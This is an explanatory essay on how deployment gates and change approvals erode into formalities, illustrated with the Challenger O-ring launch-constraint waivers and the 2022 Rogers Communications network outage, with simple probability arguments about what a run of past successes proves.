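# How deployment gates are bypassed and become formalities

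## Deployment gates and the ways around them

A deployment gate is a check or approval that a change must pass before it goes live or reaches more users. The change may be a few lines of code, a new server setting or a new AI model. Organisations run gates because changes break things. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) examined about 175,000 changes that the Dutch bank ING made in the year to October 2023 and found that about 2.4% of them, some 4,000, had caused a serious incident.

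A deployment gate can become a formality and still stay in place for years. Staff still perform the check and record the result, but it rarely stops a faulty change. This happens when people route changes around the gate or overrule its warnings, or when reviewers face more changes than they can read. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, called one form of this decline "normalization of deviance", in which a group comes to treat a departure from its own standard as acceptable. Outsiders mostly learn about these problems from postmortems, which are written accounts of an incident, its causes and the promised repairs.

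### One change, from review to release

Suppose an engineer at an online shop rewrites the code that calculates delivery charges. Her version gives the right answers, but it is slow for large baskets because it queries the database once per item, while the old code did so once per order. The example is invented, but the route that follows is common.

The first gate is code review, in which a second engineer reads the change before it joins the shared code. A careful reader can notice a misunderstood requirement, a forgotten case or, here, the repeated query. It is less certain how many faults reviewers catch in practice. *The Top 10 Adages in Continuous Deployment* (Parnin, Helms and colleagues, 2017) reports on a 2015 meeting of ten software companies. Microsoft's extensive study of its code reviews had so far found no significant reduction in defects. The main benefits were shared knowledge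 and faster training of newcomers. This is an old, second-hand result from one company, but it is a reason not to assume that a reviewed change is sound.

Automated tests come next. They run the new code on cases whose right answers the engineers already know, which is a good way to find out whether a change has broken something that used to work. Tests are usually a blocking check, meaning a failure stops the release, while an advisory check only produces a result for someone to weigh. Tests can miss problems in situations the engineers didn't think of. The shop's tests use baskets of two items, so the slow code passes.

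Someone then has to approve the release. An approver can catch problems that do not show in the code, such as a clash with another team's work, a missing plan for undoing the change, or a launch on the busiest weekend of the year. At ING, the product owner must approve every change to live systems, and the approval group consults an automated risk score from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counts as high risk. Kapel and colleagues compared these scores with what happened afterwards. Given one random change that caused an incident and one that did not, the score ranks the harmful one higher about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. About 4% of the changes with a high-risk score caused an incident, against 2.4% of all changes over the year. These figures may somewhat understate the score's accuracy, because a high score should prompt extra care, which prevents some incidents. Approvers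 also know things that the score leaves out, but an approval based mainly on the score would be close to guesswork.

The last gate is the staged rollout, which releases a new version to a small group first (the canary), then to larger groups if health measures stay within limits. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run live services, gives the example of a version that fails on 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of traffic, the overall failure rate is 1%, compared with 20% if it goes to everyone. A rise that small is hard to see on a chart of the whole service, so engineers measure the canary separately and compare it with the rest, the control group. According to *canary analysis* (2018), Google's automated system tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether either is healthy in absolute terms, so a fault that the old version already had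 will pass.

A canary could expose the slow delivery code, since real customers fill large baskets. But according to Google's guide, performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs for an hour at three in the morning would probably miss this one. A canary can also be too small, or end too early, to include the customers who would hit the fault. If it tracks measures that fluctuate for unrelated reasons, it raises false alarms, and operators learn to ignore it or switch it off. Canary releases seem valuable when run well. The navigation company Waze estimates that they can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports this figure without independent confirmation.

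CISA, FBI and ACSC's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide from American and Australian government agencies, adds a stage in which the company's own staff use the new version before the canary. It also advises that teams may need an emergency stop to halt a rollout midway. The release is complete once the last group has received the change without trouble.

### Changes that take another route

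Few organisations put every change through the full approval process. Many sort changes into three types, as the US tax authority does in the IRS *Change Management Policy* (2026). A standard change is low-risk and follows a procedure authorised in advance, so it doesn't need fresh approval each time. Renewing a security certificate in the usual way might qualify. A normal change needs its own assessment and authorisation before anyone carries it out. An emergency change gets faster treatment because it resolves a serious incident or prevents a significant disruption. Staff may record it late and complete the risk assessment afterwards. One person may also do work that the rules would otherwise split between several, provided that staff document and justify the departure. Every emergency change requires a review afterwards.

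A waiver is a recorded decision to let one release proceed although it fails or skips a requirement. The shop's director might approve this week's app with one failing accessibility test if the team promises to fix it next week. An exemption is a standing rule that lets a class of changes skip a gate. For example, the shop might let all price-list updates skip the canary. An exemption lasts longer than a waiver, which ends with its release, and can stay in force after everyone who agreed to it has left the company.

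Changes can also be exempt from a gate without anyone granting an exemption. At the 2015 meeting, several companies said that they tested code rigorously but lacked the tools to test configuration (the settings that govern how running software behaves) to the same standard. Netflix made 60,000 configuration changes a day and had no system for tracking or reviewing them. Its representative said that the company often caused itself problems as a result, and one malformed setting had once brought down the whole component that Netflix's services used to find each other. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) provides more recent but less direct evidence. It reports that changes made in response to incidents at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, were 4.6 times more likely to target server configuration than its other changes were. This evidence is less direct because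 engineers may repair configuration when the safeguards are there, even if the original fault was elsewhere.

A break-glass path is an emergency route that skips normal checks or access controls, usually with logging and later review. The name comes from fire alarms behind a pane of glass, and people use the term for two different things.

One way around a deployment gate is to skip it. GitLab, which runs a platform for storing and deploying code, allows this for emergency configuration changes. The engineer on call may approve their own change while discussing it with the others handling the incident. After the emergency, they log the change, and a colleague reviews it if nobody did so at the time.

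The other is getting into a system when the normal login fails. If a company's login service breaks, the engineer who has to repair it may be unable to log in, so the company keeps a sealed emergency account that works without the service. Opening that account doesn't itself release untested software, but it often lets the engineer change live systems by hand, and those changes go through no deployment gate.

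An emergency change doesn't have to use a break-glass path. When GitLab's engineers urgently need to change application code and quicker remedies are not enough, they fast-track the change, but the code's maintainers still review and approve it first.

### Why there has to be a way round

The trouble with allowing no bypass is easiest to see where the normal route is slow. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (Castelluccio, An and Khomh, 2017) studied the Firefox browser between 2014 and 2016, when a change passed through a development version and two stabilisation versions, each lasting six weeks, before it reached ordinary users. Even a repair finished on the last day of a development period would have waited twelve weeks. That wait is hard to defend if criminals are already using a security hole and the repair is ready. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, let a release manager move such a repair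 forward, giving up six weeks of stabilisation for each version skipped.

Attackers can reverse-engineer a published security patch to learn what it fixes, as the CISA, FBI and ACSC guide points out, and then attack everyone who has not installed it. A slow staged rollout could therefore help attackers find the flaw before most users have the patch.

Whether to skip a canary depends on the expected costs of waiting and skipping. In a made-up example, an open security hole costs a company $100,000 a day, the canary takes two days, and skipping it adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a $1 million outage. Waiting costs $200,000 and skipping costs $50,000 on average, so the company should skip the canary. If the reason to hurry is instead a marketing deadline worth $5,000 a day, waiting costs only $10,000 and the company should keep the canary. But a bypass built for the first case can also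 be used in the second, and the people under deadline are the ones estimating the costs.

AWS's *Deploy changes with automation* lists skipping automated steps through manual emergency workflows as a common anti-pattern. Avoiding such workflows is reasonable for a team whose automated checks take twenty minutes, but much less so for one whose route to deployment takes twelve weeks. A team in a hurry can often drop the days of waiting and keep the tests that run in minutes. Google, Meta and Slack are among the companies with rules meant to keep exceptions rare.

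### How much a gate stops

Three quantities determine how likely a gate is to stop a faulty change. Coverage is the share of faulty changes that actually go through the gate. Detection is the probability that the gate flags a faulty change that goes through it. Stopping power is the probability that a flagged change is in fact held back. Each applies only to the changes that remain after the step before, so they multiply:

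probability that a faulty change is stopped = coverage × detection × stopping power

In another example with invented numbers, a strong gate has coverage of 0.95, detection of 0.80 and stopping power of 0.95, which multiply to 0.72. A weak gate has coverage of 0.70, detection of 0.40 and stopping power of 0.50, which multiply to 0.14.

| Of 100 faulty changes | Strong gate | Weak gate |
|---|---|---|
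| go through the gate | 95 | 70 |
| raise a flag | 76 | 28 |
| stay out of the release | 72 | 14 |
| reach users anyway | 28 | 86 |

The two gates can look identical on paper. Both have a written policy, a named approver and a complete file of records, because even at the weak gate every bypass has an emergency ticket and every overruled warning has a waiver. None of the weak gate's individual numbers looks absurd, but their product is very low, and improving one factor helps surprisingly little. Even with perfect detection, the weak gate would stop only 35 faulty changes in 100.

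The factors also affect one another. At ING, about 24 of every 25 high-risk scores went to changes that caused no serious incident. People who see that many false alarms learn to approve changes despite the warnings, so a gate tuned to flag more faults can end up stopping fewer of them.

Coverage is the easiest factor for organisations to misjudge, because it is easier to count all releases than faulty ones. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, reports that CloudKitchens puts over 80% of its service releases through a canary, and over 95% for its most critical services. These are shares of all releases, whereas the formula needs the share of faulty releases that go through the gate. Suppose that a company makes 1,000 releases and 100 of them bypass the gate through the emergency path. If 2% of the routine releases and 8% of the emergency ones are faulty, 18 faulty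 releases go through the gate and 8 bypass it. Coverage is then 18 out of 26, or 69%, even though only 10% of all releases bypassed the gate.

That result depends on the invented assumption that hurried work is four times as faulty, and the real ratio is hard to measure. *Hot Fixing in the Wild* (Hanna, Zamorano López and colleagues, 2026) used three small language models to identify urgent repairs on the code-sharing site GitHub. With the strictest model, 29.7% of urgent repairs included changes to tests, compared with 54.4% of ordinary ones. With the loosest, the figures were close, at 50.1% and 53.7%. Under all three, developers accepted urgent repairs more often than ordinary ones. The labels are not very reliable, since overall agreement with human reviewers was only 0.37. The strictest model matched the reviewers fully but found just 37 urgent repairs. The team also kept only repairs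 that closed within 24 hours, which may favour simple ones that people accept quickly.

Urgent repairs get less testing, which suggests more faults, but they also tend to be small, and small changes are safer. Among the repairs Mozilla moved forward to its Beta version, the faulty ones had a median of 141 lines and the clean ones 32. Between 7.9% and 8.8% of the repairs moved forward introduced a new fault, depending on the version they went into. There is no matching rate for ordinary changes, so it is unclear how much haste contributed to those faults. The release managers were at first surprised that repairs for crashes and security holes so often caused new faults, then suggested that urgency might have lowered the quality of the repairs. To compare fault rates for its own urgent and ordinary releases, a company has to trace each fault back to its release and record which route that release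 took.

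## Challenger, 1986: a launch constraint waived flight after flight

NASA could trace faults to individual flights better than most software companies can trace them to releases. After almost every space shuttle flight, ships recovered the two solid rocket boosters from the sea, and engineers took them apart and inspected them. From 1981, they repeatedly found damage to the seals in the booster joints. NASA kept approving launches, and on 28 January 1986 a booster joint failed, destroying Challenger and killing all seven people on board.

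The deployment gate was the Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings that ended about two weeks before each launch. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), contractors first certified their own parts in writing. Then project managers at NASA's centres, the programme manager in Houston and finally headquarters reviewed them in turn. For the boosters, the contractor was Morton Thiokol and the centre was Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama.

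### A backup that existed on paper

Each booster was a stack of steel segments connected by field joints, and another joint connected the nozzle at the bottom. Two rubber O-rings in each joint kept the hot gas in, with the second ring as a backup for the first. A NASA rule of June 1977 required most shuttle systems to be fail-safe, meaning that they could suffer one failure and still end the mission successfully.

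A pressure test the same year showed that the backup ring might not seal. Thiokol had calculated that the joint would close under pressure, but it opened. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted two more memos objecting to the design, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either.

In November 1980 NASA classified the booster field joint as Criticality 1R, meaning that it had a backup but that its total failure could destroy the shuttle. According to the same entry, nobody could verify that the backup would work once pressure passed about 40% of the expected maximum. A year later, on the second shuttle flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring, the deepest erosion ever found on a primary O-ring in a field joint from a recovered booster. Marshall did not enter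 it in its problem-tracking system, and nobody reported it at the headquarters review for the next flight.

After further tests, Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring was unreliable, and on 17 December 1982 they reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, meaning it had no backup. The joint now violated the fail-safe rule. Instead of requiring a redesign, NASA headquarters waived the rule for the joint on 28 March 1983. The sixth shuttle flight launched a week later. Two officials told the Commission that headquarters approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead, but Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied any connection. In practice the waiver was an exemption, because the joint kept flying under it for almost three years.

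The new classification had little effect on how people reasoned. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol still believed that the second ring would seal except in rare cases where the dimensions of the parts combined badly. At a headquarters review in February 1985, the stated reasons for accepting O-ring damage still included "redundancy".

### Six waivers

In June 1985 engineers took apart a nozzle joint that had flown in April and found that its first ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded the ring by 0.171 inches, almost twice the maximum of 0.090 inches that Thiokol had calculated, and had begun to erode the second ring. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint in July.

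A 1980 Marshall letter defined a launch constraint as an open problem serious enough to block launches until someone resolved it, or until there was sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the vehicle about to fly. As Mulloy described it to the Rogers Commission, the constraint had become advisory, requiring the project only to "address" the problem at the readiness review by presenting data on whether the latest damage fell within past experience.

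Mulloy had imposed the constraint and also had the authority to waive it. He waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's final flight. According to the Commission's flight record, five of the six had heat or erosion damage at a booster joint.

He did have a technical argument. Before launch, technicians tested each joint for leaks with pressurised air. At 100 pounds per square inch, the putty in the joint could hold the air in and hide a bad ring, while 200 pounds would blow through the putty and expose it. Marshall moved the nozzle joints to the higher pressure, and the second ring had no recorded damage on the next six flights. But the air also left holes in the putty, and during launch those holes directed jets of hot gas onto the first ring. The share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% when the nozzle test went from 50 to 100 pounds, and to 88% at 200 pounds.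 NASA and Thiokol both knew that the test contributed to the damage, but they kept it because they wanted to be sure each joint passed.

The constraint was also limited to the nozzle joint. Marshall logged no similar constraint for the field joints, although they had the same two-ring arrangement and a less reliable backup. Challenger was lost when a field joint failed. NASA's rules required launch constraints to be reported to the programme manager in Houston, but neither he nor headquarters knew about this one or its waivers.

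In December 1985 Marshall asked for problems that had been open for more than six months to be closed. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer who was still working on a repair, wrote a memo requesting closure of the problem behind the constraint. He told the Commission he did so "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986 staff marked the problem as closed, which removed the constraint from the records. Mulloy testified that this was a mistake and that he had rejected the request. He also said that he had waived the constraint for Challenger, but the Commission found no record of a seventh waiver.

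### The night before launch

The forecast for the morning of 28 January was about 26°F (−3°C). At the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). On that flight, gas had blown past the first ring in two field joints and blackened the grease behind it.

On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah recommended by teleconference that NASA not launch with the rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it.

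Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call and took about thirty minutes. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerry Mason, the senior executive present, then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching.

Lund later told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol couldn't. The reversal mattered a great deal because the evidence was thin. Boisjoly had admitted on the call that he could not quantify his concern, and under the usual burden of proof that uncertainty would have counted against the launch.

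The available data linked cold to O-ring damage more strongly than anyone on the call realised. The managers compared temperatures only among the flights with damage and saw no pattern. Across all the flights, 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above had O-ring damage, compared with all 4 at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

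Nobody above Marshall with authority over the launch heard about the argument. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, spoke to the programme manager that night about the weather facing the recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy explained that no launch criterion had been violated, so no waiver was needed. That was true, because no criterion covered joint temperature. No safety specialist took part in the teleconference because, according to the Rogers Commission, nobody had thought to invite one.

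### Vaughan's explanation

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) introduced the term "normalization of deviance". She started out looking for misconduct, which by her definition required rule violations. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she explains that she therefore went through the violations the Commission had identified. She came to think that most of them were not violations, because NASA's rules allowed managers to waive requirements, and the managers had followed the procedure and signed the forms.

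In her account, the risk grew through a repeated sequence of decisions. The sequence can be condensed into four steps, and a flight in February 1984 illustrates all four.

1. **A signal of danger appears.** Engineers found erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint.
2. **An engineering analysis accepts it.** Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed.
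3. **Officials record the risk as acceptable.** Marshall's problem report concluded that the erosion was no constraint on future launches, and headquarters approved the next flight while accepting that more erosion might occur.
4. **The decision becomes the baseline for the next signal.** Erosion within the predicted limit was now expected, so it needed less explanation.

After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol presented an 18-page analysis at Marshall's review. For headquarters, this was reduced to one chart, which cited the 1984 decision as its authority and left out temperature. After the accident, Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager, found that the booster project had not counted erosion as an anomaly in the records it sent him, so there were no anomaly reports that could have alerted him.

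In Vaughan's account, each decision looked reasonable given the one before it, and nobody had to break a rule or believe they were gambling with lives. This is a more worrying explanation than misconduct, because replacing the managers or enforcing the rules more strictly would not have fixed the problem.

Any team operating a new machine has to accept some surprises, and usually it is right to. But a team that doesn't reopen its decision when a prediction fails is normalizing the problem rather than learning from it. In 1985, the nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches, far more than Thiokol's analysis had predicted. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that this should also have cast doubt on the similar analysis for the field joint. Mulloy replied that they had blamed the old leak test, which the field joints no longer used. The headquarters presentation on the damage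 did not mention that it far exceeded the prediction.

### Did managers trade safety for schedule?

The rival explanation is that managers knew the danger and launched anyway to stay on schedule. They were certainly under pressure to fly more often. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990. It had strained to fly nine in 1985 and had scheduled 15 for 1986, which it probably could not have managed. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) went further, finding that NASA and Thiokol had put schedules and cost ahead of flight safety. It blamed years of poor technical decisions by people who had the information, and put less weight on communication failures than the Commission did.

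Neither finding establishes that managers knowingly accepted a serious chance of killing the crew. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission's view was that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. The dispute is over whether they did know or only should have known.

The record from 1981 to early 1985 fits Vaughan's account better. Weeks testified that people in the programme had considered the boosters one of its least worrisome parts. Testimony after a fatal accident is self-serving, but the documents from 1984 rely on the same calculated margins. Even Boisjoly, the best-known dissenter, told the Rogers Commission that test results had given him a "comfort basis" for flying in normal conditions. The House Committee on Science and Technology noted that nobody had suggested grounding the fleet, and that Challenger's readiness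 review had followed established procedure. Even managers who cared only about the schedule would have had good reason to fear losing a shuttle, because that would stop all flights.

Her account fits the last six months less well. Boisjoly warned in writing in July 1985 that a failure in a field joint could cost lives. Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, had come to believe that the company should stop shipping motors until it fixed the seals. Marshall did not report the constraint up the chain as the rules required, and Reinartz may have violated the readiness review policy by not reporting the teleconference, according to the House committee. So the evidence supports the claim that people followed the rules reasonably well when it comes to accepting the risk, but poorly when it comes to reporting it.

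The two explanations are also largely compatible. Schedule pressure can work by changing how much evidence people demand before they stop a launch, without anyone consciously trading lives for launch dates. On the eve of launch, people needed proof to justify a delay but not to go ahead.

### Surviving as evidence of safety

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, objected to the reasoning behind the margins, calling it "a kind of Russian roulette" in which the shuttle flies with erosion, nothing happens, and people conclude that the risk is lower than they had thought. Safe flights are only weak evidence of low risk. If one flight in fifty were fatal, 24 safe flights in a row would still be more likely than not.

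In his appendix to the report, Feynman also attacked the claim that an O-ring eroded by a third of the depth at which it would fail had a safety factor of three. He compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it was supposed to carry undamaged. The bridge still stands, but it has no safety factor, because the design did not allow for any cracking. Thiokol had not designed the O-rings to erode either, so the erosion showed that engineers did not understand the joint.

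Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge such lucky escapes in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants assessed the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and well above the one who failed. In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive on in bad weather. Those who knew that earlier drives had come through similar weather by luck were more willing to drive on.

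No crew was at risk in these experiments, so they provide little evidence of how large the effect would be at NASA. But they suggest that a near miss can falsely reassure people even without schedule pressure, paperwork or an organisational culture that encourages it.

### Two other kinds of drift

Two related theories describe processes different from normalization of deviance, though people often use that term for any slow decline in safety. One is practical drift, Scott Snook's explanation in *Friendly Fire* (2000) of how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Each group gradually adapts the written procedures to its own daily work, which causes no trouble while the groups work separately. This becomes dangerous when the groups suddenly depend on one another and each assumes that the others still follow the original rules.

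Jens Rasmussen's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) describes how work can become unsafe without anyone breaking a rule. Managers push for lower cost and staff look for less effort, and both pressures move the work towards the boundary of safe operation. Nobody can see exactly where that boundary is, and an organisation may find it only by having an accident.

The difference affects how to look for the problem. At NASA the official standard changed, so reading old approvals in order would reveal the change. Under practical drift the written standard stays the same, so an auditor has to compare it with what people do. Rasmussen's drift might leave both the standard and the practice looking fine, so someone has to measure the remaining safety margin directly, for example by tracking how much time reviewers spend on each change.

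### Normalization of deviance in software firms

In *Normalization of deviance*, the programmer Dan Luu applies Vaughan's term to software companies. His framework comes from John Banja's paper on healthcare, which lists reasons why decent people break safety rules. Some staff find the rules inefficient, believe breaking them serves the patient, or think they are meant for less trustworthy people. Newcomers learn the bad practice as normal, some people are afraid to speak up, and leaders water down bad news when reporting it to their superiors.

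Luu describes an engineer at an unnamed cloud company who was certain that a configuration was right, so he pushed it after it had failed its tests and overrode the canary when that began to fail too. The configuration was correct, but it triggered a hidden bug in the software that read it. At another company, an engineer had a fix for a slow database service. To spare customers, the engineer skipped the staged rollout and sent the fix to every machine at once. It exposed a bug that caused a global outage.

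A third example involves no bypass. Many companies use a tool called flaky for tests that sometimes fail for no clear reason. The tool runs each test several times and, as companies generally use it, reports a pass if any run passes. If a real bug makes a test fail half the time, a single run has a 50% chance of catching it, but three runs under this rule have only a 12.5% chance, because all three must fail. Luu asked people at three companies what the tool did, and they all guessed that one failure would fail the test.

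Luu's evidence is mostly anecdotes from his own jobs and from acquaintances, usually about unnamed companies. Readers cannot check most of them, and he presumably picked the striking ones, so they show that these things happen but not how often. His two outage stories also fit Vaughan's theory only loosely, since in both an individual knowingly broke a rule that was still in force. The flaky tests fit better, because engineers mark them openly in the code, the build still passes, and few people remember that the standard used to be higher.

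## Rogers Communications, 2022: a risk rating lowered by past success

At NASA, a manager had to waive the launch constraint before each flight. At Rogers Communications, one of Canada's largest phone and internet companies, an algorithm could lower the risk rating of a network change, which let staff skip some checks. Earlier successes in the same project contributed to a lower rating. On 8 July 2022, a change that the algorithm had rated Low took down the company's phone, internet and television services across Canada.

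The fullest independent account is *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which the Canadian telecoms regulator, the CRTC, commissioned from the consultancy Xona Partners. It relies mostly on documents and answers from Rogers, and the published version has many redactions.

### From High to Low in six phases

Rogers ran its mobile and wired services over one core network, the central group of routers that direct traffic between customers and the wider internet. In summer 2022, it was upgrading this core in seven phases. In its first account to the CRTC, Rogers (2022) described months of planning, including a risk assessment and testing, and said the first five phases had gone ahead "without incident".

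Rogers rated the first change in the series High risk, the next ones Medium and the sixth Low. The rating fell because the earlier changes had succeeded. According to Xona, the Low rating meant that staff did not have to give the change additional scrutiny, get higher-level approval or test it in a laboratory.

The Low rating therefore worked like an exemption, but nobody had to decide that this type of change was safe enough to skip the checks. It also reduced coverage, because the change could skip laboratory testing. Xona found that the rating went against industry norms, which require close scrutiny and laboratory testing for such changes.

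Rogers (2022) gave a different account of the checks in a second set of answers to the CRTC, saying that testing, review and governance had "remained at the highest level" despite the Low rating. It said it had tested the network design, that colleagues had reviewed the written procedure, and that the change had passed a full technical and business review.

The two accounts conflict, though perhaps less than they seem to. A company can test a network design without testing the exact commands engineers will enter on the night, and Xona listed limited laboratory testing of configuration settings among the deficiencies. Xona also wrote later, after several more rounds of questions and meetings with Rogers, so it is probably the better source on what a Low rating required.

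But Rogers's answers suggest that the low rating was not the only problem. The step that caused the outage was part of the approved procedure, so if colleagues reviewed that procedure, as Rogers said, they let the faulty step through. More senior reviewers might have done the same, so the laboratory test was probably the most valuable of the missing checks.

Ron McKenzie, a Rogers executive, told members of parliament that testing could not have anticipated the fault. According to The Logic's *Rogers executives tell MPs outage was unprecedented incident*, he said it appeared only when one manufacturer's equipment began sending information to another's. Xona was not persuaded by explanations of this type. Many operators combine the same two makes of router in the same way, and the best practices for doing so are well documented. A laboratory test with both makes and a realistic amount of data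 could plausibly have exposed the fault.

### The deleted filter

Routers exchange routes, which are directions for reaching different parts of the internet. Rogers's distribution routers, which sit between customers and the core, held a very large number of routes. Their standard configuration let them pass internet routes to the core routers, and a filter limited which ones they passed.

At 4:43 a.m., Rogers staff deleted that filter from a distribution router while cleaning up its configuration. The distribution routers then began sending the core far more routes than it could handle. Core routers started failing within two minutes, and by 4:58 all of them had exceeded their memory limits.

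A simple cap on the number of routes that core routers accept, or that distribution routers pass on, could have prevented this. Without such a cap, a single wrong deletion brought down the whole core. Xona described the failure to use these safeguards as an oversight.

More than 12 million customers lost service, including businesses and the operator of a national payment system. Many people could not reach 911. Rogers's radio masts kept working after its core network failed, so many phones stayed connected to Rogers instead of switching to a rival network for the emergency call. Rogers later credited customers with five days of fees, worth about 150 million Canadian dollars.

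The outage also cut off the engineers who had to fix it. They normally managed the routers through a network that depended on the core, and they talked to one another on Rogers phones. The company lacked a good break-glass path for access, so it had to send technicians to remote sites and give staff SIM cards from its competitors.

Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause. It had made several changes that same night and suspected two main causes. Its technicians first concentrated on the core routers that had crashed rather than the distribution routers that had flooded them. Services returned gradually until about 7:00 the next morning.

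### What five successes prove

Suppose that each phase has the same probability *p* of causing an outage, and that the phases are independent. The probability of five clean phases in a row is then (1 − *p*)⁵. To find the failure rates that five successes exclude at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

Five successful phases in a row rule out only failure rates above 45%. A process that fails one time in five would still produce five straight successes about a third of the time. Rogers's record was therefore consistent with a failure rate too high to be called low-risk.

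Longer runs exclude more, but slowly:

| Clean changes in a row | Failure rates excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | above 45% |
| 15 | above 18% |
| 30 | above 9.5% |
| 300 | above 1% |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% |

Rogers's engineers had other reasons to think a phase would fail less than 45% of the time, such as their general experience with upgrades. The calculation shows that the five successes added little to that experience.

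Even this calculation is generous, because it wrongly assumes that the phases were alike. The filter was still in place on the morning of 8 July, so none of the first five phases had tested what would happen without it. Xona similarly found that the lower rating did not account for the high risk of changing how routes pass from the edge of the network to its core.

The earlier phases also started with higher ratings. If those ratings brought stricter checks, as Xona's account implies, the successes were evidence that phases were safe with the checks, but much weaker evidence that a phase would be safe without them. If a laboratory test had caught a serious mistake in the second phase, engineers would have corrected it and the phase would still have counted as a success. A record that included the faults caught by checks would be more informative, since a project with five successful phases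 and four near misses deserves a different rating from one with no near misses.

Rogers had built into its software the same inference from past success to low risk that Richard Feynman had objected to at NASA.

The same arithmetic applies to emergency bypasses. A software team that has skipped its staged rollout 30 times without an outage might propose to keep doing so. If 1 release in 200 fails, the probability of 30 clean bypasses is 0.995³⁰, or 0.86. If 1 in 100 fails, it is 0.99³⁰, or 0.74. The team would probably have a perfect record either way. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 54%.

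With 1,000 releases a year, a failure rate of 1 in 200 means about five failures a year, and a rate of 1 in 100 means about ten. But to be 95% confident that its rate was the lower of the two, the team would need about 585 releases in a row without a failure. Even if its true rate were 1 in 200, it would have only about a 5% chance of a run that long.

### When a track record is good evidence

Risk ratings should take some account of past results. Types of change that have often caused trouble deserve more scrutiny, and checking every change by hand wastes skilled people's attention when that type has gone well thousands of times. If an organisation treats every change as high-risk, its reviewers may also end up approving everything because they have too much to read.

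A track record is a good guide to risk when it covers many changes that are similar in the ways that matter. For example, if a company has renewed 3,000 security certificates with the same script and none has caused an outage, it can reasonably treat the next renewal as a standard change. Meta's risk scoring of code changes, which draws on a large history of earlier ones, is also closer to this case than to a seven-phase upgrade. But a large history doesn't guarantee a useful score, as ING's risk score was barely better than chance.

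The five clean phases at Rogers presumably showed that staff could follow the procedure, work within the night-time window and record the results properly. That could justify a little less concern about those parts of the sixth phase, but not about deleting the filter, which was new.

Changes that look alike can also differ in ways nobody has noticed. Lorin Hochstein's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* describes a Google Cloud outage in which a staged rollout went from region to region without trouble. The new code contained a fault, but nothing during the rollout caused the faulty part to run. Each successful region made the release look safer without providing any evidence about that part. Adding more regions would not have helped unless one of them had triggered the fault.

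Hochstein, a reliability engineer, has also collected outages that happened late in a series of similar changes. In Surfing Complexity's *Verizon outage report predictions*, he lists Rogers alongside the Australian operator Optus, which had a major outage in September 2025 while upgrading 18 firewalls, after 15 successful upgrades. By the calculation above, 15 successes rule out only failure rates above 18%, even if the firewalls were identical.

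These cases show that 5 or even 15 successful changes are a poor reason to drop a check on the next one. They do not show that a run of successes makes the next change more dangerous, because any failure late in a series must follow a run of successes, and nobody writes a report about the many series that finish without trouble.

A track record is also little help in judging how bad a failure would be. Rogers's five successes might have made an outage seem less likely, but the sixth phase could still take down every service that depended on the core. Suppose a laboratory test costs 100,000 Canadian dollars (an invented figure) and would reliably catch a fault like the deleted filter. Since Rogers credited customers 150 million, the test would be worth its price if the chance of such a fault were above 1 in 1,500. Rogers would have needed about 4,500 similar changes without an outage to rule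 out a chance that high from its record alone. Counting the harm to customers would raise the number of changes needed.

A risk score should therefore have a floor for changes that could cause a disaster. Past success might reduce the paperwork or the number of people who must approve the change, but it should not remove the one test that could reveal a mistake. The extra tests will take time, and most will find nothing. Applying the rule to all of a company's thousands of small changes would be wasteful, but few changes can bring down a national network.

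### The new algorithm and the other repairs

Rogers replaced its algorithm after the outage. Xona reports that the new method has two steps, but the published report redacts both. The new method would have rated the July change High because it would have treated the change as "restricted", a type that needs a stricter audit and approval from the company's technical hierarchy.

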